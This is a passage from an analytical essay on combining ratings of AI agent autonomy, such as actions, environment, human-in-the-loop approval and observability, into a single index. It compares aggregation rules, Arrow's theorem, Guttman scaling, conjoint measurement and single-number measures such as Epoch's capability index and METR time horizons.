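| GPT-Academic | 12 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| AutoTx | 11 | 48 | 2 | 3 |
| Dream Team, h2oGPT | 11 | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Composio | 11 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

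The product ranks the applications exactly as the equally weighted geometric mean does. It keeps the order given by the sum and breaks most of the sum's ties by ranking the application with more even scores higher. The minimum and the maximum produce mostly ties. The minimum ties AutoTx with AutoGen Studio and Letta with GraphRag_Ollama, while the maximum separates only GraphRag_Ollama from the rest.

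The ranking by product depends on where the numbering starts, as it does with the risk priority number. With the codes 0, 1 and 2, every sum falls by 5 and the ranking by sum stays the same, but seven of the ten products become 0. With the codes 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, AutoTx's product overtakes GPT-Academic's, at 12.7 to 11.7.

### Which rule fits autonomy

Using the minimum score makes sense when the weakest dimension limits the whole capability. In agriculture, Liebig's law of the minimum states that the scarcest essential nutrient limits a crop's growth, however plentiful the others are. Similarly, an agent that plans well but cannot remember its plan will fail at long tasks.

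If a person must approve every action, an agent does little without human involvement, however powerful its tools. Yet adding the scores ranks GPT-Academic, which always consults its user, above Composio, which never does. Anyone who regards approval as a bottleneck will object to that order. But taking the minimum over all five dimensions can lower an agent's score for features that don't limit what it does. Letta gets the lowest possible minimum only because it gives its users a dashboard or explanations, and being watched does not stop an agent from acting.

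A maximum suits hazards that a single unrestricted dimension can create. An agent with access to patients' medical records can leak them even if it has no long-term memory and controls no other agents. Other hazards depend on two dimensions together. Missing logs do little harm in a system that can only hold a conversation, and the freedom to run any code matters less inside a well-sealed container. For actions and environment, the lower of the two ratings may therefore be a better guide to an agent's possible impact than their average. An index could use one rule within a group of dimensions and another between groups.

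The geometric mean can also give contradictory rankings when someone reverses the scales. Suppose that human control on each dimension is 1 minus autonomy. The lopsided agent, with autonomy ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, then has control ratings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The even agent has 0.6 for autonomy and 0.4 for control throughout. By the geometric mean, the lopsided agent is both less autonomous (0.43 against 0.60) and under less control (0.21 against 0.40). The arithmetic mean avoids this because the averages for autonomy and control always add up to 1. Anyone who multiplies autonomy ratings therefore has to explain why an uneven profile should count as less autonomy rather than less control. Reversing the scales also swaps the minimum and the maximum, so the choice between those two depends on which end of the scale matters.

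### The AAI-Index

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* proposes the AAI-Index, a weighted geometric mean of ten axes. One axis is autonomy itself, which depends on how many actions an agent takes without interruption. The others are generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, embodiment (the reliable and safe control of a robot), accuracy of beliefs about the world, and tasks completed per dollar. The paper uses the geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems, even though a 0 on any axis then makes the index 0.

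An agent can easily score 0 on one of these axes, because each runs from 0 at a chosen baseline to 1 at a chosen target, and the baseline is typically the performance of a well-tuned single agent. An agent that excels on nine axes but only matches the baseline on the tenth therefore scores 0 overall if the index is a product or a minimum.

The baseline also affects how a geometric mean ranks agents with no zero scores. Suppose agent A has raw scores of 0.9 and 0.5 on two equally weighted axes, and agent B has 0.7 and 0.6. If both axes run from 0 to 1, A leads by 0.67 to 0.65. If the baseline on both is raised to 0.4 and the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B leads by 0.41 to 0.37.

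The scale also sorts agents into levels, mainly through threshold gates. The two lowest levels both require a self-revision score of 0, so every agent that fits their definitions has an index of 0, and the index cannot rank these agents. The paper's illustration, which uses invented data, doesn't follow the formula. It gives an agent with no self-revision an index of 0.40, which equals the plain average of the nine axes in the table. Even if the printed 0.00 for self-revision is rounded from a value just under 0.005, the formula gives at most about 0.22 with the paper's weights for software.

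Embodiment causes the most obvious problem. An agent that exists only as software cannot control a robot, so it would score 0 on this axis and its index would be 0 however capable it is. To prevent this, the paper sets the weight of embodiment to zero for such agents and gives more weight to planning, memory and tools. As a result, software agents and robots no longer share an index. Suppose a software agent scores 0.6 on all nine remaining axes, so its index is 0.60. Its developer then connects it to a robot arm, which it controls badly, scoring 0.1 for embodiment. If its other scores stay the same, the paper's weights for robots lower its index to 0.49, although the agent can still do everything it could do before.

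The embodiment axis is also a composite, the geometric mean of reliability, safety, and agreement between simulated and real performance. One critical incident, such as a severe injury, sets the safety score to 0, which reduces the whole index to 0 whenever embodiment has any weight. A robot does not become less autonomous by injuring someone, though this rule may be reasonable for a measure of readiness for deployment.

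### The ARC framework

The TrustX framework, ARC, uses both an average and a maximum. Liu and colleagues score an agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions of risk, including the reversibility of its actions and the sensitivity of its data. They compute the average, keep the highest single score, and assign a tier:

- Low risk, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium risk, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
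- High risk, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy.

Levels 3 and 4 on that scale can also lift a borderline case from low to medium.

Liu and colleagues keep the average in order to distinguish the medium tier from the low one, but it never does so. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1, so the second condition for low risk adds nothing. If the average is 1.5 or more, some dimension must score at least 2, which already rules out the low tier. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy level, the tier is simply the highest of the twelve scores. Four of the typical profiles that Liu and colleagues score show this:

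| Type of agent | Average | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Decision support system | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

The decision support system has a fairly low average, but working with regulated data is enough to put it in the high tier. An agent that scored 2 on all twelve dimensions would average 2.00 and still be in the medium tier.

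Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They also discuss the objection that the rule is too restrictive, citing software that transcribes medical consultations, which Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They think early warnings help developers build in safeguards.

Another drawback of taking the maximum over many dimensions is that nearly every profile lands in the high tier. Of the 531,441 possible profiles, one is low, 4,095 are medium and the rest, over 99%, are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over the possible profiles, but even if each dimension had only a 10% chance of a 3, independently of the others, 72% of agents would be in the high tier. None of the seven typical profiles in the paper is in the low tier. The tier also doesn't reflect partial improvement,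 since an agent with twelve high scores stays in the high tier until its developer has lowered all twelve.

### Which formulas suit which scales

The shifts that reversed the order of AutoTx and GPT-Academic, and of agents A and B, are examples of a general problem, which is that a change of scale can change a ranking. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, illustrate this with two bodies of water. Water A contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended solids per litre, and water B contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding the numbers ranks B as more polluted, by 0.23 to 0.20. If the solids are also measured in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 for A and 90.14 for B, so A ranks as more polluted. Multiplying the numbers ranks B as more polluted in either case, because a change of unit multiplies both products by the same factor.

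The opposite is true of temperatures, where switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit can change which product is higher but not which average is higher. A day with 0 °C in one city and 30 °C in another has a higher average than a day with 10 °C in both, on either scale. But its product is lower in Celsius (0 against 100) and higher in Fahrenheit (2,752 against 2,500), because the two scales have different zeros.

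Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, turned such observations into a general result. They call an index meaningful if no permitted change to the numbers alters its ranking of profiles. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, summarises which formulas pass this test. The index must vary continuously with the numbers and must not fall when one of them rises:

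| What may change without loss of information | Formulas whose ranking stays the same |
|---|---|
| The zero and the unit of each dimension, separately | A single dimension, ignoring all others |
| The zero of each dimension separately, the unit only for all together | Weighted sums |
| The unit of each dimension separately; the zeros are fixed | Weighted products of positive numbers |
| The unit, only for all together; the zeros are fixed | Power means, among others |

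In the last case, if the index must also be separable and must rise whenever any dimension rises, only the power means and formulas that rank profiles identically to them remain. An index is separable if the level at which two profiles agree on some dimensions does not affect how they rank against each other. In the first case, no formula remains if the index must rise whenever any dimension rises.

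An ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that preserves order, so if each dimension has its own ordinal scale, averaging or multiplying the ratings is not meaningful. If all the dimensions share one scale, renumbering it does not change how agents rank by their minimum, median or maximum rating, because the same rating stays lowest, middle or highest. A weighted sum requires equal steps within each dimension and a fixed ratio between the steps of different dimensions. A product requires true zeros, so it could combine hours worked without supervision and money spent without approval, and the ranking would be the same in minutes and euros. The levels that Cihon and colleagues define have no true zero, and the zeros in the AAI-Index depend on the chosen baselines.

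The problem is worse when the dimensions use different types of scale. Welsch notes that some water quality indices combine temperature with quantities of pollutants, and that no formula can do so meaningfully. An autonomy index that combined levels with hours would have the same defect.

There are two ways around these limits. One is to convert the dimensions to a common unit using known exchange rates. For example, a kiloton of phosphorus feeds the overgrowth of algae and other plants about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so one can add the two after converting them. If someone changes a unit, they adjust the weight to match. Nobody has established comparable rates for autonomy. The other way is to have experts rank the 243 possible profiles directly, which avoids the limits because the result applies only to formulas for numbers on a continuous scale.

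A formula can pass the test and still be wrong for an index. Welsch points out that the geometric mean implies a particular degree of compensation, which may differ from what the index's maker considers appropriate.

### Dimensions as voters

Majority voting among the dimensions also avoids arithmetic on levels. da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe it as non-compensatory in the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's strict sense, because it counts only the direction of each difference, not its size. It therefore does not penalize a severe shortfall more than a slight one. For example, GPT-Academic ties with AutoGen Studio because each is rated higher on one dimension, even though GPT-Academic's human-in-the-loop rating is two levels lower.

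Majorities can also form cycles. Take three agents with the following ratings:

| Agent | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Profile A is higher than B on dimensions 1 and 2, B is higher than C on dimensions 1 and 3, and C is higher than A on dimensions 2 and 3. If the profile that is higher on more dimensions ranks as more autonomous, A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. If a developer changed an agent's profile from C to B, then to A, then back to C, each update would count as an increase in autonomy, although the agent ended where it began. With equal weights, the sum, product, minimum and maximum each give all three profiles the same score.

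The ten AutoGen applications contain no such cycle. Ranking them by majority places AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System, Letta, Langflow and GPT-Academic in a tie for first, followed by Composio, Dream Team, h2oGPT and AutoTx, also tied, with GraphRag_Ollama last.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem is about elections, but it applies to an index if the dimensions take the place of voters and the agents that of candidates. The ratings on a dimension then put the agents in order, as a ballot does with candidates. Arrow set four conditions for a rule that turns such orders into one overall ranking:

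- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- If one agent is higher than another on every dimension, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two agents depends only on which of them is higher on each dimension. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single dimension decides every comparison in which it separates the agents.

With three or more agents, no rule can meet all four conditions and still produce a complete and consistent ranking. The second condition is hard to give up for an autonomy index, because an agent that scores higher than another on every dimension dominates it. The first is almost as hard to give up. Cycles are rarer when dimensions tend to agree, but the maker of an index cannot know the profiles of future agents.

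Independence is easier to give up. Copeland's method scores each agent by its wins minus its losses in pairwise majority comparisons, which always produces a ranking. A, B and C each score 0 and tie. If B is removed, C ranks above A, so the order of A and C depends on whether B is on the list. Welsch considers this harmless for a fixed list, such as a given set of countries, but not for continuing comparisons to which new cases are added. A register of AI agents is a continuing comparison, since new agents keep arriving.

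A composite index with fixed codes and weights violates Arrow's independence condition for a different reason. Adding a third agent never changes the order of the first two, but that order depends on the size of the differences between them as well as the direction. On two dimensions, (3, 1) has a higher sum than (1, 2), while (2, 1) has a lower sum than (1, 3). In both pairs the first agent is higher on the first dimension and lower on the second, so Arrow's condition requires both pairs to be ranked the same way. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the sum only because adding the scores assumes that a level on one dimension is worth a definite amount on another.

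The fourth condition, that no dimension be a dictator, can also be rejected. A dictator is objectionable in an election because other people's wishes stop counting, and this objection doesn't apply to dimensions, which have no wishes. Someone who thinks autonomy is mainly acting without approval could rank agents by the human-in-the-loop rating and use the other dimensions only to break ties. AutoTx, which never consults its user, would then rank above h2oGPT, which consults its user about when to stop, and GPT-Academic would be near the bottom. This ranking needs neither exchange rates nor equal steps between levels, but an agent with one extra level of consultation would always rank lower, however much freedom it had on the other four dimensions.

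## Whether the dimensions measure one thing

The choice of weights and aggregation rule would matter much less if all the dimensions measured the same underlying quantity. For example, the average of several thermometer readings in a room is a good estimate of the temperature, even if some readings are weighted more than others. If the dimensions of autonomy measure different things, their average doesn't estimate any such quantity, and the weights and aggregation rule determine what the index means.

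### Effects of autonomy or parts of it

An index is *reflective* if its parts are assumed to be effects of one unobserved quantity, called a latent variable, as thermometer readings are effects of temperature. It is *formative* if its parts make up the quantity by definition. Socioeconomic status, for example, is usually a combination of education, income and occupation, so a pay rise increases someone's status rather than resulting from it.

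In the simplest reflective model, the rating on dimension i is

xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ,

where θ is the latent variable, the loading λᵢ fixes how strongly dimension i responds to it, and eᵢ is an error unrelated to θ or to the other errors. A formative index is just a formula, such as the weighted sum, and makes no claim about causes.

The two kinds of index need different evidence. If θ and all the ratings have variance 1, the reflective model implies that the correlation between dimensions i and j is λᵢλⱼ. If a higher rating always means more autonomy, all the correlations should therefore be positive. Among agents with the same θ, the dimensions should be unrelated. Dropping a dimension should make the estimate less precise without changing what it estimates.

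A formative index implies nothing about how its dimensions correlate. Its maker has to show that the dimensions cover everything that belongs to autonomy and nothing else, and has to defend how much of one dimension makes up for less of another. Dropping a dimension changes what the index measures. Even the list of dimensions is hard to defend, because researchers define autonomy differently. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness"; the others include interaction with the environment, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* counts properties similar to these three as parts of autonomous agency.

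One way to tell whether a dimension is part of autonomy or only a sign of it is to change that dimension alone and see whether autonomy changes. Holding a match under a thermometer raises its reading but doesn't warm the room, so the reading is only a sign of the room's temperature. But when a developer changes AutoGen's setting for human input from "always" to "never", the application becomes more autonomous, so human-in-the-loop seems to be part of autonomy. Observability is less clear, because removing a dashboard makes an agent harder to watch, but the agent arguably acts as independently as before.

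The distinction also affects how to interpret incomparable agents. AutoGen Studio is higher than Letta on observability and lower on orchestration. In a reflective model, one application has more of the latent variable, and measurement error makes at least one of these differences misleading. In a formative index, both differences are real, and the ranking depends only on the exchange rate between the two dimensions.

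The ratings of the ten AutoGen applications fit a reflective model poorly. When the ratings are coded 1, 2 and 3, the six correlations among actions, environment, orchestration and human-in-the-loop are all positive, from 0.09 to 0.83, but the four correlations with observability are all negative, from −0.14 to −0.50. The first principal component accounts for 53% of the variance in the standardised ratings, but with only ten applications, chance alone produces sizeable correlations. The average squared correlation is 0.19, and randomly shuffled ratings would average 0.11.

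### When the total loses nothing

A single number works best when the dimensions form a Guttman scale, an idea the sociologist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are taller than 150, 160, 170 and 180 centimetres. Anyone who answers yes to 170 also answers yes to 150 and 160. If someone answers yes three times, we know which three questions those were, so we can work out every answer from the total.

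Agents form a Guttman scale if, for any two different profiles, one is at least as high as the other on every dimension. Each profile then has a different total, so anyone who has the list of profiles can recover an agent's ratings from its total. Every set of positive weights and every increasing coding gives the same ranking. But the size of the gaps between totals depends on the coding, so a Guttman scale establishes an order and not an interval scale.

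With five dimensions of three levels each, a chain can contain at most 11 of the 243 possible profiles. Each step in a chain must raise at least one rating and lower none, and the lowest profile is only ten levels below the highest in total. The longest chain among the AutoGen applications has only three profiles.

A chain also doesn't prove that the dimensions have a common cause. If developers always granted freedoms in the same order, such as tools first, then internet access, then exemption from approval, their agents would form a perfect chain even though each freedom was a separate decision.

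### Six systems, active and idle

*The Autonomous Agency Scale*, by the independent researcher Samuel Presgraves, comes closer to a chain. Presgraves rates six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. At level 1, a system reacts only to explicit triggers, at level 2 it follows rules or schedules, and at level 3 it adapts to its context. At level 4 it starts activities of its own accord, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals. Every system gets two ratings on each dimension, one for active use and one for periods when no user is engaging with it:

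| Dimension (active / idle) | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Social agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
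| Self-awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Goal formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

Airi is a companion that runs continuously. Hermes, Manus and Claude Code are agents that carry out tasks, and Siri and ChatGPT are consumer assistants.

In active use, one system dominates the other in 12 of the 15 pairs. Hermes and Manus have identical ratings, and the other two pairs are incomparable. Both involve Claude Code, which rates below Siri and ChatGPT on temporal persistence because it keeps context only within a session. If Claude Code rated 2 instead of 1 there, the six systems would fall into a single order, with Airi first, the three task agents tied, then Siri, then ChatGPT. Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern, since shuffling the ratings on each dimension among the six systems would leave about 3 ordered pairs on average.

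The idle ratings alone are also close to a chain, with 12 ordered pairs and 3 incomparable ones, but the order is different. ChatGPT comes last in active use but dominates both Manus and Claude Code when idle. With all fourteen ratings together, 10 pairs are ordered and 5 are incomparable. The ratings are therefore easier to explain with two quantities than with one. The first is how independently a system works on a task, and the second is what it does between tasks.

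The evidence is weak, mainly because Presgraves, who developed Airi, did all the rating alone. A rater who has a general impression that one system is more autonomous than another may rate it higher on every dimension. This halo effect would produce a chain whatever the systems are like. Airi dominates the other five systems, which accounts for five of the ordered pairs. Among those five systems, dominance orders 7 of 10 pairs in active use and only 5 of 10 when the idle ratings are included.

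The evidence behind the ratings is also uneven. Presgraves used Airi for about eleven months but rated the other systems provisionally, mostly from documentation, published system prompts and product behaviour as of May 2026. Airi's idle ratings of 4 also depend on a disputable distinction. To reach level 4 when idle, a system must stay active with no prompts, schedules or outside events to trigger it. Airi has an internal timer, which Presgraves does not count as a schedule because it only gives the system time to run and doesn't determine what it does. Rejecting this argument would lower the 4s to 2s and Airi's average idle rating from 3.86 to 2.14, but Airi would still dominate every other system.

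Presgraves concedes that averaging the levels "assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weight across dimensions" and recommends the full profile as the more meaningful result. If the active ratings did form a chain, these assumptions would still affect how far apart the averages are, but not their order.

### What experienced users do

Ratings of this kind mostly describe what a product can do. The usage study by Anthropic describes what people let an agent do, and its indicators of autonomy diverge. Users of the coding agent Claude Code who have had fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval, meaning that no action needs their permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more. They do so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent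 starts working until it stops.)

The agent therefore has more autonomy with experienced users when measured by approvals, but less when measured by interruptions. If both reflected one latent variable, such as how much users trust the agent, interruptions should fall as auto-approval rises. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Someone who checks each action beforehand rarely has to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run steps in when something goes wrong. Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from users adjusting their settings, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

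An index that added the percentage of auto-approved sessions and subtracted the percentage of interrupted turns would rise as users gained experience, unless interruptions had more than five times the weight of auto-approvals. The data don't determine that weight, and the two percentages have different denominators, sessions and turns.

The indicators also differ on how autonomous agents are on complex tasks. Among actions taken by customers' agents through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, however, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures come from different products and can both be true, but an index could rate agents as more or less autonomous on complex tasks depending on which indicator it included.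 Even for a single indicator, the trend can depend on the statistic used. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length almost doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic also tried to rate autonomy directly. It had its model Claude score almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10, where a low score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. For example, cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2.

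These scores avoid explicit weights because Claude, the rater, makes one overall judgement. But Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, so it is unclear which considerations went into a score or how Claude weighed them. Anthropic calls the scores "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements" and says they are more meaningful for comparing actions than individually. The ratings also don't provide evidence that autonomy has a single dimension, since a rater who has to give one number will do so even if autonomy has several.

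### Autonomy as a design choice

In a footnote, Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment and says it depends on the model, the product and how the user supervises. Feng and colleagues emphasise the developer's role because they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. In their view, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

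If this is right, capability does not raise an agent's ratings on every dimension, and correlations between the dimensions depend on developers' reasons for combining settings. An agent that works overnight may need both the ability to run code and exemption from approval, which makes these two dimensions correlate positively. But a developer who removes the approval step may add a dashboard to compensate. The AutoGen ratings are consistent with this. The five applications with dashboards or explanations average 2.8 on human-in-the-loop, compared with 2.2 for the five that only keep logs. Ten applications are too few to show that developers were compensating.

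Correlations that arise in this way reflect current design practice and can change with it. An index maker who used them to choose weights would have to recalculate the weights whenever developers started combining the settings differently.

Autonomy and capability aren't fully separate. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, and people have reason to leave a more reliable agent alone. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests capability was not the only cause of the growth.

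### One dominant factor in AI capability

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do, show a much clearer correlation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks. The correlation is almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this agreement to give each model a single number. It is an item-response model, a type of statistical model from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

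1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores, so a model doesn't have to take every test. This makes the ECI a reflective index. It treats benchmark scores as effects of capability, and estimates from the data how much information each benchmark provides. Most composite indices of autonomy have no such model behind them.

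Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as the basis of the index. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. In November, Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which estimates uncertainty better.

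Other researchers have found a similarly dominant factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks studied. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, and a standard comparison with random data supported keeping only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models.

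A dominant factor can arise without a single ability behind it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the distinction between psychometric *g* and psychological *g* from research on human intelligence. Psychometric *g* is the statistical fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychological *g* would be a single capacity that causes this. Some theories accept psychometric *g* but reject psychological *g*. For example, each test may draw on many small abilities, and the results correlate because the tests share some of them.

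AI models' scores on different benchmarks also correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted all the scores for release date, the factor's estimated share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have fallen at all.

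Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who increases it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. The post also finds a smaller second component in the scores, which is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. Because most of the models that score highest on it are versions of Claude, the post treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

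The single number also leaves some things out. GPT-6 Astra led overall, but it scored 170 on an index limited to mathematics and 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Like many pairs of agents, these two models are incomparable. Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores on a benchmark left out of the calculation better than a single average does. For the four benchmarks of economically valuable work, three factors explained 81% of the variance and the average explained 77%. The factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, but the second figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a real change.

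Neither of Epoch AI's explanations for a dominant factor applies to autonomy. Feng and colleagues' argument counts against the idea that a single ability makes agents autonomous in every respect. Developers try to raise all benchmark scores at once, but they generally don't do the same with the dimensions of autonomy, because many customers want an agent that asks before it spends their money.

### A single number without a composite

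METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a different kind of single number for each model, called a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, records whether the agent succeeds, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

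If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes a human, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t),

where p is the chance of success and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. In METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6. With that value, an agent with a horizon of two hours should succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

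This calculation never trades one dimension off against another, because every result is a success or a failure and the tasks are ordered by one quantity, human working time, which has a true zero and a familiar unit. To check that the resulting number is meaningful, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a domain out of its main analysis if human time predicts success too weakly for most of the models. An average of autonomy ratings, by contrast, produces a number even when the ratings are unrelated.

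The choice of tasks still acts somewhat like a choice of weights. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A horizon for a mixture of the two would depend on their proportions. The estimates can also be imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

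The time horizon is expressed in units of time, but it measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work independently. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, and an agent with a horizon of many hours could still ask for permission at every step. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* treats the horizon as separate from its own subject because a system that accomplishes a great deal when given a task may do nothing without one.

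### Deriving a common scale from comparisons

The dimensions of autonomy may fit on a common scale even if they have no common cause. In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to derive such a scale from the order of whole profiles. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, doesn't require anyone to choose codes or weights first. A panel only has to judge whether one of two profiles is more autonomous or both are equally so. If the judgements meet certain conditions, one can assign numbers to the levels of each dimension so that adding up each profile's numbers reproduces the panel's order. These numbers form interval scales with a common unit.

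With only two dimensions, actions and human-in-the-loop, a profile is a pair of levels in that order. If the panel judges (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally autonomous, then moving from level 1 to level 2 on actions adds as much autonomy as moving from level 1 to level 2 on human-in-the-loop. If it also judges (3, 1) and (2, 2) equally autonomous, then moving from level 2 to level 3 on actions adds that same amount. The panel has then shown that the two steps on actions are equal without assigning any numbers, which the separate ratings could not do.

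The judgements first have to form a complete and consistent order. If some pairs of agents are permanently incomparable, as the small-improvement argument suggests, the order cannot be complete.

They must also satisfy independence, which means that the order of two levels on one dimension does not depend on the level of the other. Someone violates this condition if they think the ability to run code adds nothing when a user must approve every action, but adds a lot when nobody has to. The benchmarks in the ECI show a similar failure. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score higher on WeirdML (39% against 25%), while one with 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI (72% against 59%). Which benchmark is easier therefore depends on the model, so adding one number for the model to one for the benchmark cannot reproduce the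 order of the scores. Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere, but this depends on the assumed curve.

The condition specific to the theory is double cancellation. Here is one instance:

1. (2, 1) is at least as autonomous as (1, 2).
2. (3, 2) is at least as autonomous as (2, 3).
3. So (3, 1) must be at least as autonomous as (1, 3).

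To see why, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the values of the levels of actions and b₁, b₂ and b₃ those of human-in-the-loop. The first two judgements mean that a₂ + b₁ ≥ a₁ + b₂ and a₃ + b₂ ≥ a₂ + b₃. Adding them and cancelling a₂ and b₂ gives a₃ + b₁ ≥ a₁ + b₃. A panel could easily accept the first two comparisons and reject the third. The profile (3, 1) describes an application that can run any code but always consults its user, and (1, 3) describes one that can only hold a conversation but never consults anyone. If the panel judges (1, 3) to be more autonomous, no choice of weights or coding of the levels can make a weighted sum agree with all three judgements.

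The remaining conditions are more technical. One requires that a change on either dimension can always be offset exactly by a change on the other, and another that no difference is infinitely larger than another. If at least three dimensions matter and independence holds for every group of them, double cancellation follows from the other conditions.

Scales with three levels are too coarse to guarantee that a change on one dimension can be exactly offset by a change on another. A computer can instead check whether any set of values reproduces all the panel's judgements. If one does, the judgements usually limit the size of each step only to a range. The resulting scale would also reflect what this panel means by autonomy, and a panel of developers might produce a different scale from a panel of supervisors.

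None of the autonomy schemes discussed so far reports a test of these conditions. A test requires comparing whole profiles, but the schemes' ratings mostly cover one dimension at a time. A first test would take little work, because the actions and human-in-the-loop dimensions have only nine combinations, so a panel would have 36 pairs to judge.

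## Three composite indices that their makers revised or dropped

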